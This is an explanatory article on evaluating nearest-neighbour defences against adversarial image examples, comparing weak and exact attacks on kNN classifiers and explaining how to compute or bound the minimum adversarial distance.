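# Strong kNN attacks as baselines for testing nearest-neighbour defences

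## What does an attack measure, and why are nearest-neighbour classifiers hard to attack?

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier stores a set of labelled training points. When a new input arrives, it finds the k stored points closest to that input and returns their most common label. With k = 1, it returns the label of the single nearest point.

Around 2018, researchers began to use this rule as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Neural networks that classify images are prone to such errors even when the change is too small for a person to notice. A kNN defence tries to resist them by searching for nearest neighbours at test time, either among raw training images or among the features a neural network computes from them. The first tests were encouraging. But the standard attacks follow the gradient of a neural network,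 and a nearest-neighbour vote has no useful gradient, so a good result could mean either that the defence was robust or that the attack could not have worked. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) found that several kNN defences can look robust only because the attack used to test them is weak, and offered a stronger attack as a baseline for future tests.

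### Distances and bounds

An attack starts with an input x that a classifier f labels correctly. For a greyscale image, x is a list of pixel brightnesses. The attacker adds a change δ, a list of the same length, and succeeds if f(x + δ) differs from f(x).

Two measures of the size of δ recur in this literature. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ ("l-infinity") norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits usually used to test kNN defences, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an l∞ norm of 0.1 but an l2 norm of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 for both. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that limits on these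 norms match real attackers poorly, but defend such limits because they are precise and because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

The quantity of interest is the minimum adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change that alters the answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, write it as

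ε* = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

In a simple example with k = 1, a training point labelled "circle" is at (0, 0), one labelled "triangle" is at (4, 0), and the input is at (1, 0). Points to the left of the vertical line x = 2 are nearer to the circle, so the true minimum distance ε* is 1 (strictly, slightly more, because points on the line are tied). If an attack pushes the input diagonally, up and to the right, it crosses the line at (2, 1), having moved about 1.41. This adversarial example proves that ε* is at most 1.41. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on ε* in this way, though a poor attack gives a loose one.

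An attack that pushes the input to the left never crosses the line, so it fails. This failure is compatible with ε* being 1, 10 or any other value.

Verification gives a lower bound on how far the input must move before its classification changes. The input lies 1 away from the circle and 3 away from the triangle. After a move of length r, it is at most 1 + r from the circle and at least 3 − r from the triangle, so the circle stays nearer as long as r is below 1. This holds in every direction, including those nobody has tried, so 1 is a lower bound. Here it equals the true distance. On real data, there is usually a gap between the shortest successful move found by attacks and the lower bound that can be proved, though exact algorithms can close it in some cases.

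Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because of this asymmetry. The defender has to show that no attack works, but can only run some of them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The original evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence with full knowledge of how it works. A failed attack can count as evidence of robustness, but only to the extent that the same attack is known to find adversarial examples where they exist.

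### From one input to a whole test set

Papers usually summarise their results as either the mean size of the smallest successful change across the test inputs or the robust accuracy at a radius r. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both unchanged and under every change of norm up to r. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) reports both measures, with robust accuracy at l2 radii of 1, 2 and 3.

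An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 test images right, and an attack finds adversarial examples within radius 2 for 40 of those 95. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified version, is 42 per cent at that radius. Robust accuracy is at most 55 per cent, and may be far lower, because the attack leaves the other 55 images undecided. If a verification method proves 30 of them safe, robust accuracy is between 30 and 55 per cent. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) call robust accuracy "astuteness" in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They note that it cannot be measured directly without a certified lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their experiments approximate it by resistance to standard attacks, as nearly all experiments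 in this area do.

### Voronoi cells and the missing gradient

If the training points are red and blue dots on a sheet of paper, each dot has a region around it that is closer to it than to any other dot. These regions are the Voronoi cells for k = 1. They are polygons that together cover the sheet, and each side lies halfway between two neighbouring dots. Colouring each cell like its dot shows how the classifier labels every point on the sheet. The minimum adversarial distance for an input in a red cell is the distance to the nearest blue cell, and the closest point of that cell may lie on a side or at a corner.

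For larger k, each cell belongs to a group of k training points. With k = 3, the same three training points are the nearest ones throughout a cell, and crossing a side replaces one of them with another. The number of cells becomes very large. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, give an upper bound of "n choose k" cells for n training points, each with up to k(n − k) sides. For 2,000 training points and k = 5, that is up to about 265 trillion cells.

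Inside any one cell, the k nearest points stay the same, so their vote does too. The usual attacks fail here because they rely on scores that vary smoothly with the input, as a neural network's do. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the error grows as that pixel brightens, takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. For a kNN classifier, the gradient is zero for every pixel inside a cell, and there is no gradient at the border, where the vote may change. In the toy case above, the classifier gives the same answer at (1, 0) and at (1.9, 0), although the second point is ten times closer to the line, so an attacker who sees only the vote cannot tell which point is closer.

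When k is greater than 1, even crossing a border may give the attacker no information. For example, if the three nearest neighbours are two reds and a blue, and a different blue replaces the first, the label stays red.

Putting a neural network in front of the search does not by itself help the attacker. The network has gradients, but the chain rule multiplies them by the gradient of the vote, which is zero, so the product is zero too. Gradient-based kNN attacks instead use the distances from the input to the stored points, which vary smoothly.

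Security researchers use the term gradient masking for defences that leave an attacker without usable gradients. Carlini and colleagues warn that masking can make gradient attacks fail without making adversarial examples any rarer. A kNN classifier masks gradients by construction, whether or not its designer intended it to.

### What the attacker knows

Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows both the model and the defence mechanism, a black-box attacker knows neither, and a grey-box attacker knows some of the ingredients, such as the training data or the family of models. They argue that the grey-box case is often the realistic one, since attackers rarely know everything. Carlini and colleagues follow the stricter rule of computer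 security and assume that the attacker knows the inner workings of the defence. They allow the defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

An attacker with full knowledge of a neural network knows its weights, but plain kNN has no weights. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) observe that the training set is "in some sense, equivalent to the weights", and they assume the attacker knows all of it, along with k and the distance measure. If the neighbour search runs on a network's features, the attacker also knows the network's parameters. The attacker can change the test input but not the training set.

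The threat model matters a good deal for kNN defences, because a defender might treat a private database as a secret. Dubey and colleagues report that their defence breaks under a pure white-box attack but stays effective when the attacker has only a comparatively small image collection. However, a database of billions of images poorly meets the conditions for a legitimate secret, because a defender could hardly replace it in seconds, as they could a leaked key.

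### The defences and the reasons for trusting them

Some defences use raw inputs and change the training set. Wang and colleagues proved in 2018 that with a small, fixed k, the robustness of kNN falls to zero as the training set grows wherever the true label is uncertain, because every input there ends up close to points of both classes. A very large k fixes this in theory. With k of the order of √(dn log n), for n training points in d dimensions, robustness approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible one for the data. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images, that means a k of roughly 23,000, ignoring constants, which is useless in practice. So they kept k = 1 and removed training points until those with opposite labels were far apart, while keeping points with confident labels.

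Yang and colleagues use a simpler pruning method, which removes the fewest points needed to leave differently labelled points at least 2r apart. By the reasoning from the toy case, this should help 1-NN, because an input at distance s from a remaining point has to move at least r − s before a point of another class becomes nearest. This guarantee vanishes once s reaches r, so it depends on the coverage of the training set.

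*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) supports the same conclusion with a geometric argument. It shows that 1-NN is robust when every point's label is certain. The argument is that real data occupy a thin surface in the space of possible inputs, and that Voronoi cells stretch far out from this surface in the directions that adversarial changes are thought to take.

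Plain kNN is inaccurate on most high-dimensional data, however, so the other defences search among network features. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use the features from every layer. Each layer of a network produces a representation of the input, and Deep kNN (DkNN) finds the k training points whose representations at that layer are closest to the input's. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. It compares this count with those for a calibration set of held-out images whose labels are known. The label's score is the share of calibration images with a count at least as high. DkNN predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility. Suppose there are four layers with 75 neighbours each, and 30 of these 300 neighbours have a label other than "7". If 150 of 750 calibration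 images have counts of 30 or more, the score of "7" is 0.2.

Their case for robustness is that a misclassified image starts out, as raw pixels, in the right class, so some layer must move it to the wrong one, and a check at every layer should detect the change. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to make the image resemble the wrong class at all layers, including the early ones that respond to simple shapes, which ought to require a change large enough to alter what a person sees.

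The 2019 defence by Sitawarin and Wagner searches for neighbours in a single layer of a network. They train the network, freeze it, store that layer's representations of all training images and replace the network's final step with a kNN vote. They expected the network and kNN to complement each other. A robust network responds little to small changes, so it is poor at separating similar images of different classes. kNN can draw sharp distinctions if distances are meaningful, and the network's features are meant to make them meaningful. They also tried the defence on networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

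Dubey and colleagues use far larger databases, of up to 50 billion web images. They take features from a layer of an image network, compress them by pooling and linear dimensionality reduction, and find the 50 nearest images in the database. The output is a weighted average of the network's predictions for those neighbours. They hypothesise that an adversarial change moves an image off the surface of natural images, to a place that no physical process could have produced, and that replacing the image with its natural neighbours moves it back.

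These are reasonable grounds for trying the defences. But for the three that search network features with a large k, they are expectations about where adversarial examples should lie, and no proven lower bound supports them. The measured robustness was based on attacks that failed or needed large changes.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" does double duty in this literature. A baseline attack is one that every robustness claim for a class of defences should withstand before anyone takes it seriously, and this is the role that Sitawarin and Wagner proposed for their 2020 attack. In the same paper they also call adversarial training a strong baseline, and there they mean a reference model: a network, undefended or adversarially trained, that a new defence should beat. Yang and colleagues likewise offer both their attack and their pruning defence as baselines. (To add to the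 confusion, the 2019 paper on Deep kNN uses the word for its simplest attacks, which a better attack should outdo.)

A fair comparison needs strong attacks on both the reference network and the kNN defence. Suppose a well-tested attack fools the network with a mean change of 2.5, while a makeshift attack needs 3.0 to fool the defence. These figures don't establish that the defence is more robust, because each is only an upper bound on the smallest mean change that fools the classifier. The defence's figure may be much further above its true minimum, so a stronger attack on the defence could reverse the ranking.

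## How far off can a weak attack be?

For 1-NN on MNIST, one simple attack gives a mean distance about three times the true minimum, and in constructed examples the error can be arbitrarily large. Researchers can measure the error exactly for 1-NN because they can find the true minimum by solving a series of quadratic optimisation problems.

### Three simple attacks

The mean attack moves the input towards the average of another class. Sitawarin and Wagner used it as a deliberately simple baseline in their 2019 paper on Deep kNN. The attacker averages the training images of each wrong class, picks the average m closest to the input x, and moves x towards m along the line (1 − c)x + cm, where c runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the average. The attacker then uses binary search to look for the smallest c at which the classifier makes a mistake. The attack works on any classifier because it needs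 only some training data and the classifier's predictions. But it tends to make the image look like the target class, so a person is more likely to notice the change.

The straight-line attack, which the same paper calls "naive", aims at individual training points. For k = 1, the attacker moves the input straight towards each training point whose label differs from the input's true label, stopping when the classifier's answer changes, and keeps the shortest of these moves. This always succeeds, because an input that reaches a training point gets that point's label.

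For larger k, one point can't win the vote, and trying every group of k points would take too long. The attack instead builds a single cluster, starting with the nearest wrong-label point and repeatedly adding the point of the same class closest to the cluster's current average, until the cluster has k/2 members, rounded up. For k = 5, that is three points, enough for a majority. The attack then moves the input towards the cluster's average. It can now fail, because the k nearest neighbours of that average may not include all the cluster's members.

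The substitute attack is older and comes from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016). It replaces 1-NN with a differentiable function. Each training point z receives the weight exp(−‖z − x‖²), so nearby points count for much more than distant ones. A label's score is the total weight of the training points with that label, divided by the total weight of all training points. The attacker fools this substitute and hopes the real classifier makes the same mistake.

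Papernot and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. They were studying whether adversarial examples made for one type of model also fool another. In one experiment they set ε to 0.3 so that nearly all the altered images would fool the model they were made for. They didn't need to find the smallest change that would work, but anyone who reuses the attack to measure robustness needs to find it.

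### A refuted claim of optimality

For k = 1, the straight-line search can miss the optimal adversarial example. The input only has to enter a training point's Voronoi cell, and the shortest way into the cell may run in a different direction from the line to the point. Sitawarin and Wagner wrote that the search finds the optimum, in time proportional to the number of training points. Wang and colleagues showed the problem with a diagram in 2019, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) raised the same objection in *AdvKnn*.

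Two training points are enough to show the problem, one of class A at (0, 0) and one of class B at (2, 0). The input is at (0, h), directly above A. The border between the two cells is the vertical line x = 1. The input reaches it by moving 1 to the right, so the true minimum distance is 1 for any h.

The straight-line attack heads for (2, 0) instead. It meets the border halfway, at (1, h/2), after travelling

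√(1 + h²/4).

For h = 0 this is 1, the correct answer. For h = 4 it is 2.24, and for h = 100 it is about 50. An evaluator who tests the h = 4 input at radius 1.5 would record it as robust, although a move of just over 1 changes its label. A longer search would not help, because the attack has already tried the only wrong-label point.

The border between two training points is perpendicular to the line that joins them, so only movement parallel to that line brings the input closer to the border. If the attack's path makes an angle θ with that line, the path is 1/cos θ times as long as it needs to be. For h = 4, θ is about 63 degrees. As θ approaches 90 degrees, this factor grows without limit, which is why Wang and colleagues say the straight-line solution can be arbitrarily bad.

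Moving the input at right angles to the border repairs the attack when there are only two training points. With many, the input may run into other cells on the way, and the closest point may be a corner where several borders meet. Wang and colleagues note that the number of such intersections can be exponential.

The substitute attack happens to do well on the two-point example. At a position (u, v), the smoothed score of class B is

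1 / (1 + e^(4 − 4u)).

The height v drops out because it adds the same amount to both squared distances. The gradient therefore points directly right, and an attacker who follows it in small steps reaches the border after moving a distance of 1.

### The error on real images

Wang and colleagues ran these attacks against 1-NN on 100 correctly classified test images from MNIST and 100 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They tuned every attack until it succeeded on all the images, so each mean covers the same inputs. The times are totals for 100 images.

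| Method | MNIST: mean l2 distance | Multiple of exact | Time (seconds) | Fashion-MNIST: mean l2 distance | Multiple of exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1.491 | 1.00 | 178 | 1.128 | 1.00 |
| Substitute | 1.616 | 1.08 | 164 | 1.264 | 1.12 |
| Straight line, ten targets | 1.755 | 1.18 | 512 | 1.413 | 1.25 |
| Straight line, one target | 1.851 | 1.24 | 145 | 1.446 | 1.28 |
| Class mean | 4.561 | 3.06 | 41 | 4.179 | 3.70 |

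The mean attack's error is large enough to reverse a verdict on robustness. The exact mean on MNIST is 1.491, so at most 49 of the 100 images can have a minimum distance of 3 or more, because 50 such images would bring the mean to at least 1.5. The mean attack's result of 4.561 is compatible with all 100 images being safe at a radius of 3.

Relying on the mean attack would also make a comparison with neural networks misleading. In their 2020 experiments on MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner measured a mean l2 distance of 1.40 for an ordinary network and 2.83 for an adversarially trained one. The comparison is rough because those figures come from a different set of test images. Judged by the mean attack alone, 1-NN would look far more robust than the adversarially trained network, but its exact value is close to that of the ordinary network.

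The straight-line attack is much more accurate, finding distances 18 to 24 per cent above the minimum on MNIST. Trying ten targets instead of one closed only about a quarter of the gap and took almost three times as long as computing the exact minimum. Sitawarin and Wagner's version would try all of the roughly 54,000 training images with a different label, which could shorten the distance further, but every candidate would still lie on a line towards one of them. For 1-NN at least, there is little reason to use the weaker attack to save time.

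The substitute came closest in this test, but that ranking doesn't hold everywhere. Yang and colleagues measured similar gaps in the l∞ norm on nine two-class datasets, with the image data reduced to 25 dimensions. A straight-line attack on 1-NN gave distances between 1.2 and 2.9 times the exact minimum, while the substitute gave between 1.5 and 6.4 times. On one pair of Fashion-MNIST classes, the exact mean distance was 0.029, compared with 0.080 for the straight-line attack and 0.187 for the substitute. The straight-line attack beat the substitute on eight of the nine datasets, and a black-box attack beat it on seven, even though the substitute attack uses the whole training set. A good result for a simple attack in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will do well in another.

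Weak attacks also make it hard to tell how k affects robustness. Wang and colleagues tested k from 1 to 9 on only the MNIST digits 0 and 8. Under the straight-line attack, the mean distance rose from 2.89 to 4.17, which suggests that larger k makes the classifier much more robust. Under the mean attack, it fell slightly, from 5.28 to 5.18. Under their own stronger attack, it rose from 2.49 to 3.79, so part of the increase may be real. But the proven lower bound fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.18, and the increase may instead come from the attacks getting worse as the number of cells grows.

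### Averages over different images

Wang and colleagues could compare mean distances because every attack succeeded on every image. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 results for plain kNN are harder to compare because they averaged the l2 distance over successful attacks only. The classifier they attacked labelled 95.74 per cent of clean MNIST test images correctly, and the success rates below are calculated from the drop in accuracy.

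| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Approximate success rate | Mean l2 distance of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean | 5.89% | 94% | 8.611 |
| Straight line towards a cluster | 78.34% | 18% | 8.599 |
| Gradient, l2 | 9.89% | 90% | 6.565 |
| Gradient, l∞ limit of 0.2 | 85.14% | 11% | 5.282 |

The straight-line attack failed on about four in five images, and the l∞ attack on nearly nine in ten. Their averages in the last column leave out those images, which may well be the ones that need the largest changes. This may be why, in that column, the straight-line attack does as well as the mean attack and the l∞ attack does best of the four.

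Suppose ten images have true minimum distances of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A perfect attack finds all ten distances and reports a mean of 5.5. A poor attack succeeds only on the first three images, with changes 50% larger than necessary (1.5, 3 and 4.5), so it reports a mean of 3. It looks almost twice as good as the perfect attack, although it did worse on every image. The comparison becomes fair if the evaluator uses only images on which both attacks succeeded, or counts each failure as an infinite distance and compares medians.

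The l2 gradient attack succeeds about as often as the mean attack, and its changes are about a quarter smaller. But its mean change of 6.565 is only an upper bound on the mean smallest change that would fool the classifier on the images where it succeeded, and probably a loose one.

### Why the attacks fail

Some attacks aim at the wrong target, such as the average of a class, which can lie far from the class member nearest the input. Suppose the input in the two-point example is at (0, 0), on top of the class A point, and class B has a second point at (2, 12). The average of class B is then (2, 6). An attack that moves towards this average reaches the border at (1, 3), after a move of 3.16, while the true minimum is still 1.

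When k is large, choosing a nearer target can make an attack fail more often. Sitawarin and Wagner were surprised that their straight-line attack did so much worse than the mean attack, and concluded that the choice of target samples can strongly affect the success rate. A plausible reason is that a cluster close to the input may have many training points of the correct class around it. The average of the wrong class is further away but deeper inside that class, so the mean attack succeeds more often and makes large changes.

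Other attacks have the wrong objective. The straight-line attack reduces the input's distance to a training point instead of its distance to the border. The substitute attack uses a smoothed vote that can disagree with the real one. If one class B point lies at squared distance 1 from the input and two class A points lie at squared distance 1.2, 1-NN predicts B. The substitute gives B a weight of 0.37 and A a combined weight of 0.60, so it still predicts A. An attacker who waits for the substitute's prediction to change will move the input further than necessary.

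The substitute's gradient can also vanish. If the nearest point of the correct class is at squared distance 30 and the nearest wrong one is at 50, the wrong point has about two billionths of the correct point's weight, and a small step barely changes the scores. The substitute also matches kNN poorly when k is large, because it is a smoothed version of 1-NN and leaves out the vote among k neighbours, and Li and colleagues reject it in that case.

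The l∞ attack in the table above used a norm badly matched to kNN, so the 85 per cent accuracy is not good evidence that kNN resists l∞ changes of up to 0.2. A change of 0.2 to every pixel of an MNIST image has an l2 norm of 5.6, and the l2 version of the attack needed 6.565 on average. The l∞ attack was therefore limited to smaller l2 changes than the l2 attack typically needed, and would probably have failed often even if adversarial examples existed within the limit. Sitawarin and Wagner themselves suspected that 0.2 was too small, and that l∞ was a poor choice for a classifier that compares images by Euclidean distance. In 2020 they tested only l2 attacks, explaining that gradient-based methods generally do not work well for finding the smallest l∞ change.

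Using Euclidean distance doesn't protect a classifier against l∞ changes. If two training images of different classes differ by the same amount in all 784 pixels, moving an input an l2 distance of 1 from one towards the other changes each pixel by less than 0.04. Wang and colleagues found that l∞ changes of up to 0.1 raised the error of 1-NN on MNIST from 3.41 to 27.06 per cent, and their verification method confirmed that 27.06 per cent was exact. The failed gradient attack was allowed changes twice as large but raised kNN's error only to about 15 per cent. The two classifiers may use different values of k, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat the attack's failure as evidence of robustness.

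Finally, an attack with a sensible target, objective and norm may still stop too early. In the 2019 experiments, the mean and straight-line attacks used only five steps of binary search. Halving a line five times locates the border to within 1/32 of the line's length, so the recorded change can be too long by up to that amount. The gradient attack ran for 400 steps but checked whether the image was misclassified only at steps 320, 360 and 400, so it did not record any smaller adversarial example it passed earlier. Sitawarin and Wagner wrote that they had made minimal effort to choose the attack's settings and that their default penalty might produce unnecessarily large changes.

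Sitawarin and Wagner reran their 2019 gradient attack in 2020 on plain kNN with k = 5. It succeeded on 97 per cent of images with a mean distance of 3.32, about half the 2019 figure. Differences in the classifier and test images may explain some of the drop, but better attack settings may also have contributed.

Evaluators can look for this problem by giving the attack more steps, starting points or targets and seeing whether its results improve. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that attacks have converged, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats that advice for current evaluations. But this check only detects searches that are too short. In the two-point example with h = 4, the straight-line attack converges to 2.24, so running it longer does not help.

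## When can the true minimum distance be computed or bounded?

An evaluator cannot tell from an attack's results alone whether it has converged on the wrong answer, but a proven lower bound limits how large the error can be. For 1-NN with Euclidean distance, Wang and colleagues compute the exact minimum distance for an MNIST image in about two seconds. For larger k, an evaluator usually has only upper and lower bounds, which may be far apart, and for kNN on network features there is seldom a useful lower bound.

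### Exact distances for k = 1

To change the label of an input x, the attacker has to bring x + δ nearer to some training point of another class than to every training point of x's own class. Wang and colleagues write this as a separate problem for each other-class point x_j:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to ‖x + δ − x_j‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − x_i‖² for every own-class point x_i.

The length of the shortest δ across all these problems is the minimum adversarial distance. The constraints leave out the remaining points from other classes, because the classifier is still wrong if one of them is nearer than x_j.

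The constraints look quadratic, but ‖x + δ‖² appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is linear in δ:

(x_j − x_i) · δ ≥ (‖x − x_j‖² − ‖x − x_i‖²) / 2.

Geometrically, x + δ must lie on x_j's side of the flat border halfway between x_i and x_j. The two-point example from the discussion of weak attacks has only one such constraint, 2δ₁ ≥ 2, where δ₁ is the horizontal movement. The shortest δ that satisfies it moves the input right by 1, whatever the input's height.

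A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program. The ones here are convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and known algorithms solve them in polynomial time. There are fewer than n programs for n training points, so the whole calculation takes polynomial time too. A cell can have very many corners, but the quadratic program finds the cell's nearest point without listing them. For neural networks with the common ReLU activation, finding the minimum distance is NP-hard.

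Yang and colleagues reached the same result in a more general setting. Their region-based attack works on any classifier that divides the input space into convex regions with one label each, including kNN, decision trees and random forests. The attack finds the closest point in every region with a different label and keeps the closest of these. They prove that this point is the optimal adversarial example.

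A polynomial-time method can still be slow. Solving about n programs with up to n constraints each takes more than n³ steps if done directly. Wang and colleagues needed 20 seconds to solve one program with 6,000 training points using a commercial solver, and a single MNIST image involves about 54,000 programs.

Most of these programs don't need to be solved. Wang and colleagues sort the other-class points by distance from x and solve the program for the nearest one first. Suppose this gives a successful change of length 1.5. For each of the other points, a quick calculation gives a lower bound on the length its program would return. If that bound is above 1.5, the algorithm skips the point, and the result is still exact. On MNIST, this screening leaves an average of 2.53 programs per image. Without the sorting, it leaves 25.49 and the running time more than quadruples, presumably because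 the early solutions are longer and rule out fewer points.

The remaining programs are also easier to solve than they look, because at the solution the altered input touches only some of the borders around x_j's cell, about 50 on average in a sample of MNIST programs. A solver that adjusts one constraint at a time, always picking the one expected to make the most progress, was more than 60 times faster than standard solvers on a tenth of the MNIST training set.

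An evaluator who only wants a good attack can stop early, because the remaining work serves to prove that no closer adversarial example exists. On MNIST, solving only the program for the nearest other-class point gave a mean distance of 1.530, and solving the first ten programs gave 1.491, which equals the exact mean to three decimal places.

### A lower bound without a solver

The quick calculation used for screening comes from the dual of the quadratic program. Write a_i for x_j − x_i and c_i for the right-hand side of the linear constraint, so that each constraint reads a_i · δ ≥ c_i. Now give every constraint a weight λ_i of zero or more. For any δ that satisfies all the constraints,

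½‖δ‖² ≥ ½‖δ‖² − Σ λ_i (a_i · δ − c_i),

because the sum on the right cannot be negative. The right-hand side is smallest when δ = Σ λ_i a_i, and there it equals

Σ λ_i c_i − ½‖Σ λ_i a_i‖².

Every choice of weights therefore gives a lower bound on ½‖δ‖². The dual problem is to find the weights that give the largest lower bound. For these programs, the largest lower bound equals the true minimum, provided x_j does not coincide with an own-class point.

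Wang and colleagues get a closed formula by allowing only one weight to differ from zero. The best single weight is c_i/‖a_i‖², and the resulting bound on ‖δ‖ is c_i/‖a_i‖, which is the distance from x to the border between x_i and x_j. To get into x_j's cell the attacker has to cross all such borders, so the furthest one counts. But the attacker is free to pick any x_j, so the final bound takes the easiest:

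ε* ≥ min over j of max over i of (‖x − x_j‖² − ‖x − x_i‖²) / (2‖x_j − x_i‖),

with negative values replaced by zero.

In the two-point example, the squared distances from the input to the two training points are 4 + h² and h², and the points are 2 apart. The bound is 4/(2 × 2) = 1 for every h, which equals the true minimum. By comparing this bound with the straight-line attack's distance of 2.24 at h = 4, an evaluator could see that the attack might be overestimating the minimum by a factor of more than two.

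The formula gives less than the true minimum when the nearest point of the cell is a corner. For example, with own-class points at (0, 2) and (2, 0), an other-class point at (2, 2) and the input at (0, 0), the input has to move at least 1 right and 1 up, so the true minimum is √2, or about 1.41. The formula gives only 1, because each border is 1 away. Putting a weight of ½ on each constraint instead gives ½‖δ‖² ≥ 1, which recovers the true minimum. On real images, using one weight loosens the bound only modestly. The formula's bound averaged 1.370 on MNIST, where the exact mean was 1.491, and 1.073 on Fashion-MNIST, where it was 1.128.

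A simpler bound is half the difference between the input's distance to the nearest other-class point and its distance to the nearest own-class point. It needs only the triangle inequality, so it works for many kinds of distance, but it can be much looser. In the corner example it gives 0.41. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) proves that the border-based bound is never worse. The classifiers in that paper compare an input with stored examples that training can adjust, and 1-NN is the special case in which the stored examples are the training points.

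Voráček and Hein also show when exact computation stops being practical. If the classifier uses Euclidean distance, the smallest change can be found in polynomial time whether the evaluator measures it in the l2, l∞ or l1 norm (l1 is the sum of the changes to all pixels). If the classifier uses l1 or l∞ distance, the problem is NP-hard in five of the six combinations, all except a classifier with l1 distance and an attacker limited in l∞.

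The quadratic program above lets δ push a pixel's brightness below 0 or above 1, so the closest "adversarial example" might not be a valid image. Voráček and Hein point this out and add the pixel range as a constraint, which can raise the minimum but never lower it. The exact mean of 1.491 from Wang and colleagues is therefore a lower bound for an attacker who must produce a valid image. The difference could matter on MNIST, where most of each image is black background that cannot get any darker.

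### Why larger k is harder

The region-based attack is still optimal when k is greater than 1, but it has to search the cells of groups of k training points. The table gives the maximum number of cells for 2,000 training points and the time a full search would take at one millisecond per cell.

| k | Cells, at most | Sides per cell, at most | Time at 1 ms per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,999 | 2 seconds |
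| 3 | 1.33 billion | 5,991 | 15 days |
| 5 | 265 trillion | 9,975 | 8,400 years |

Many of these cells are empty because no position in space has those particular k points as its nearest neighbours. For any fixed k, the number of cells is polynomial in n, so Yang and colleagues are right that their attack runs in polynomial time, but it can still be too slow for an evaluator to run on 100 test images.

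Their approximate version searches only a few cells. It takes the training points closest to the input that have a different label, 50 of them in the 3-NN experiments, and looks for the point nearest the input in each one's cell. It may miss the closest adversarial example, since the closest adversarial cell may not contain any training point. With 2,000 training points split evenly between two classes, the attack could examine at most 1,000 cells. Yang and colleagues' argument that the attack always returns a valid adversarial example holds for k = 1 but not for k = 3. They reason that every cell it searches contains a training point with a different label, but for k = 3 that point's two other nearest neighbours can outvote it. The cell may then have the input's own label, so the attack should check the label before accepting the cell.

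Wang and colleagues shorten the search differently. For k = 3 and two classes, they pick two other-class points and one own-class point, then look for the smallest δ that brings the input nearer to both other-class points than to any own-class point except the one picked. At most one own-class point can then be among the three nearest, so the vote changes. Each choice of points gives a quadratic program, but with 1,000 points in each class there are about 500 million choices.

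Their attack, QP-greedy, selects one group of other-class points with the same label, just large enough to win the vote, and solves a program to find a position where all of them are nearer than every own-class point. If no such position exists, it tries another group. It then identifies the own-class points that constrained the solution, which are those with nonzero weights in the dual. Because the attack can succeed even with (k − 1)/2 own-class neighbours, it drops that many of these points from the constraints and solves the program again, which can shorten the change. Like the approximate region-based attack, QP-greedy produces a real adversarial example and hence an upper bound on the minimum distance. The bound is not guaranteed to be close to the minimum, because a different group might have needed a much smaller change.

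### Searching outwards

*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2020) introduces GeoAdEx, an algorithm that handles the large number of cells by visiting them in order of distance from the input. It starts in the input's own cell and expands the search until it reaches a cell with a different label. It keeps the sides of cells in a priority queue, a list that always returns the side closest to the input.

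1. Find the cell that contains the input and put its sides in the queue.
2. Remove the nearest side from the queue and look at the cell behind it.
3. If that cell has a different label, stop and return the distance to the side.
4. Otherwise, if the cell is new, add its sides to the queue. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at distance 1. A straight line from the input to that point passes through a chain of cells, and every side the line crosses is at most 1 away from the input. The algorithm removes all of those sides before any that are farther away, so it can't miss the chain. It also can't stop too soon, because no adversarial side is closer than 1.

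An unfinished search is also useful, because sides leave the queue in order of increasing distance. If time runs out just after the algorithm has removed a side at distance 0.7, no adversarial example is closer than 0.7. The shortest distance to any adversarial side found so far gives an upper bound. Wang and colleagues had already published both kinds of bound for k up to 9, although Sitawarin and colleagues write that no earlier method for kNN provided both.

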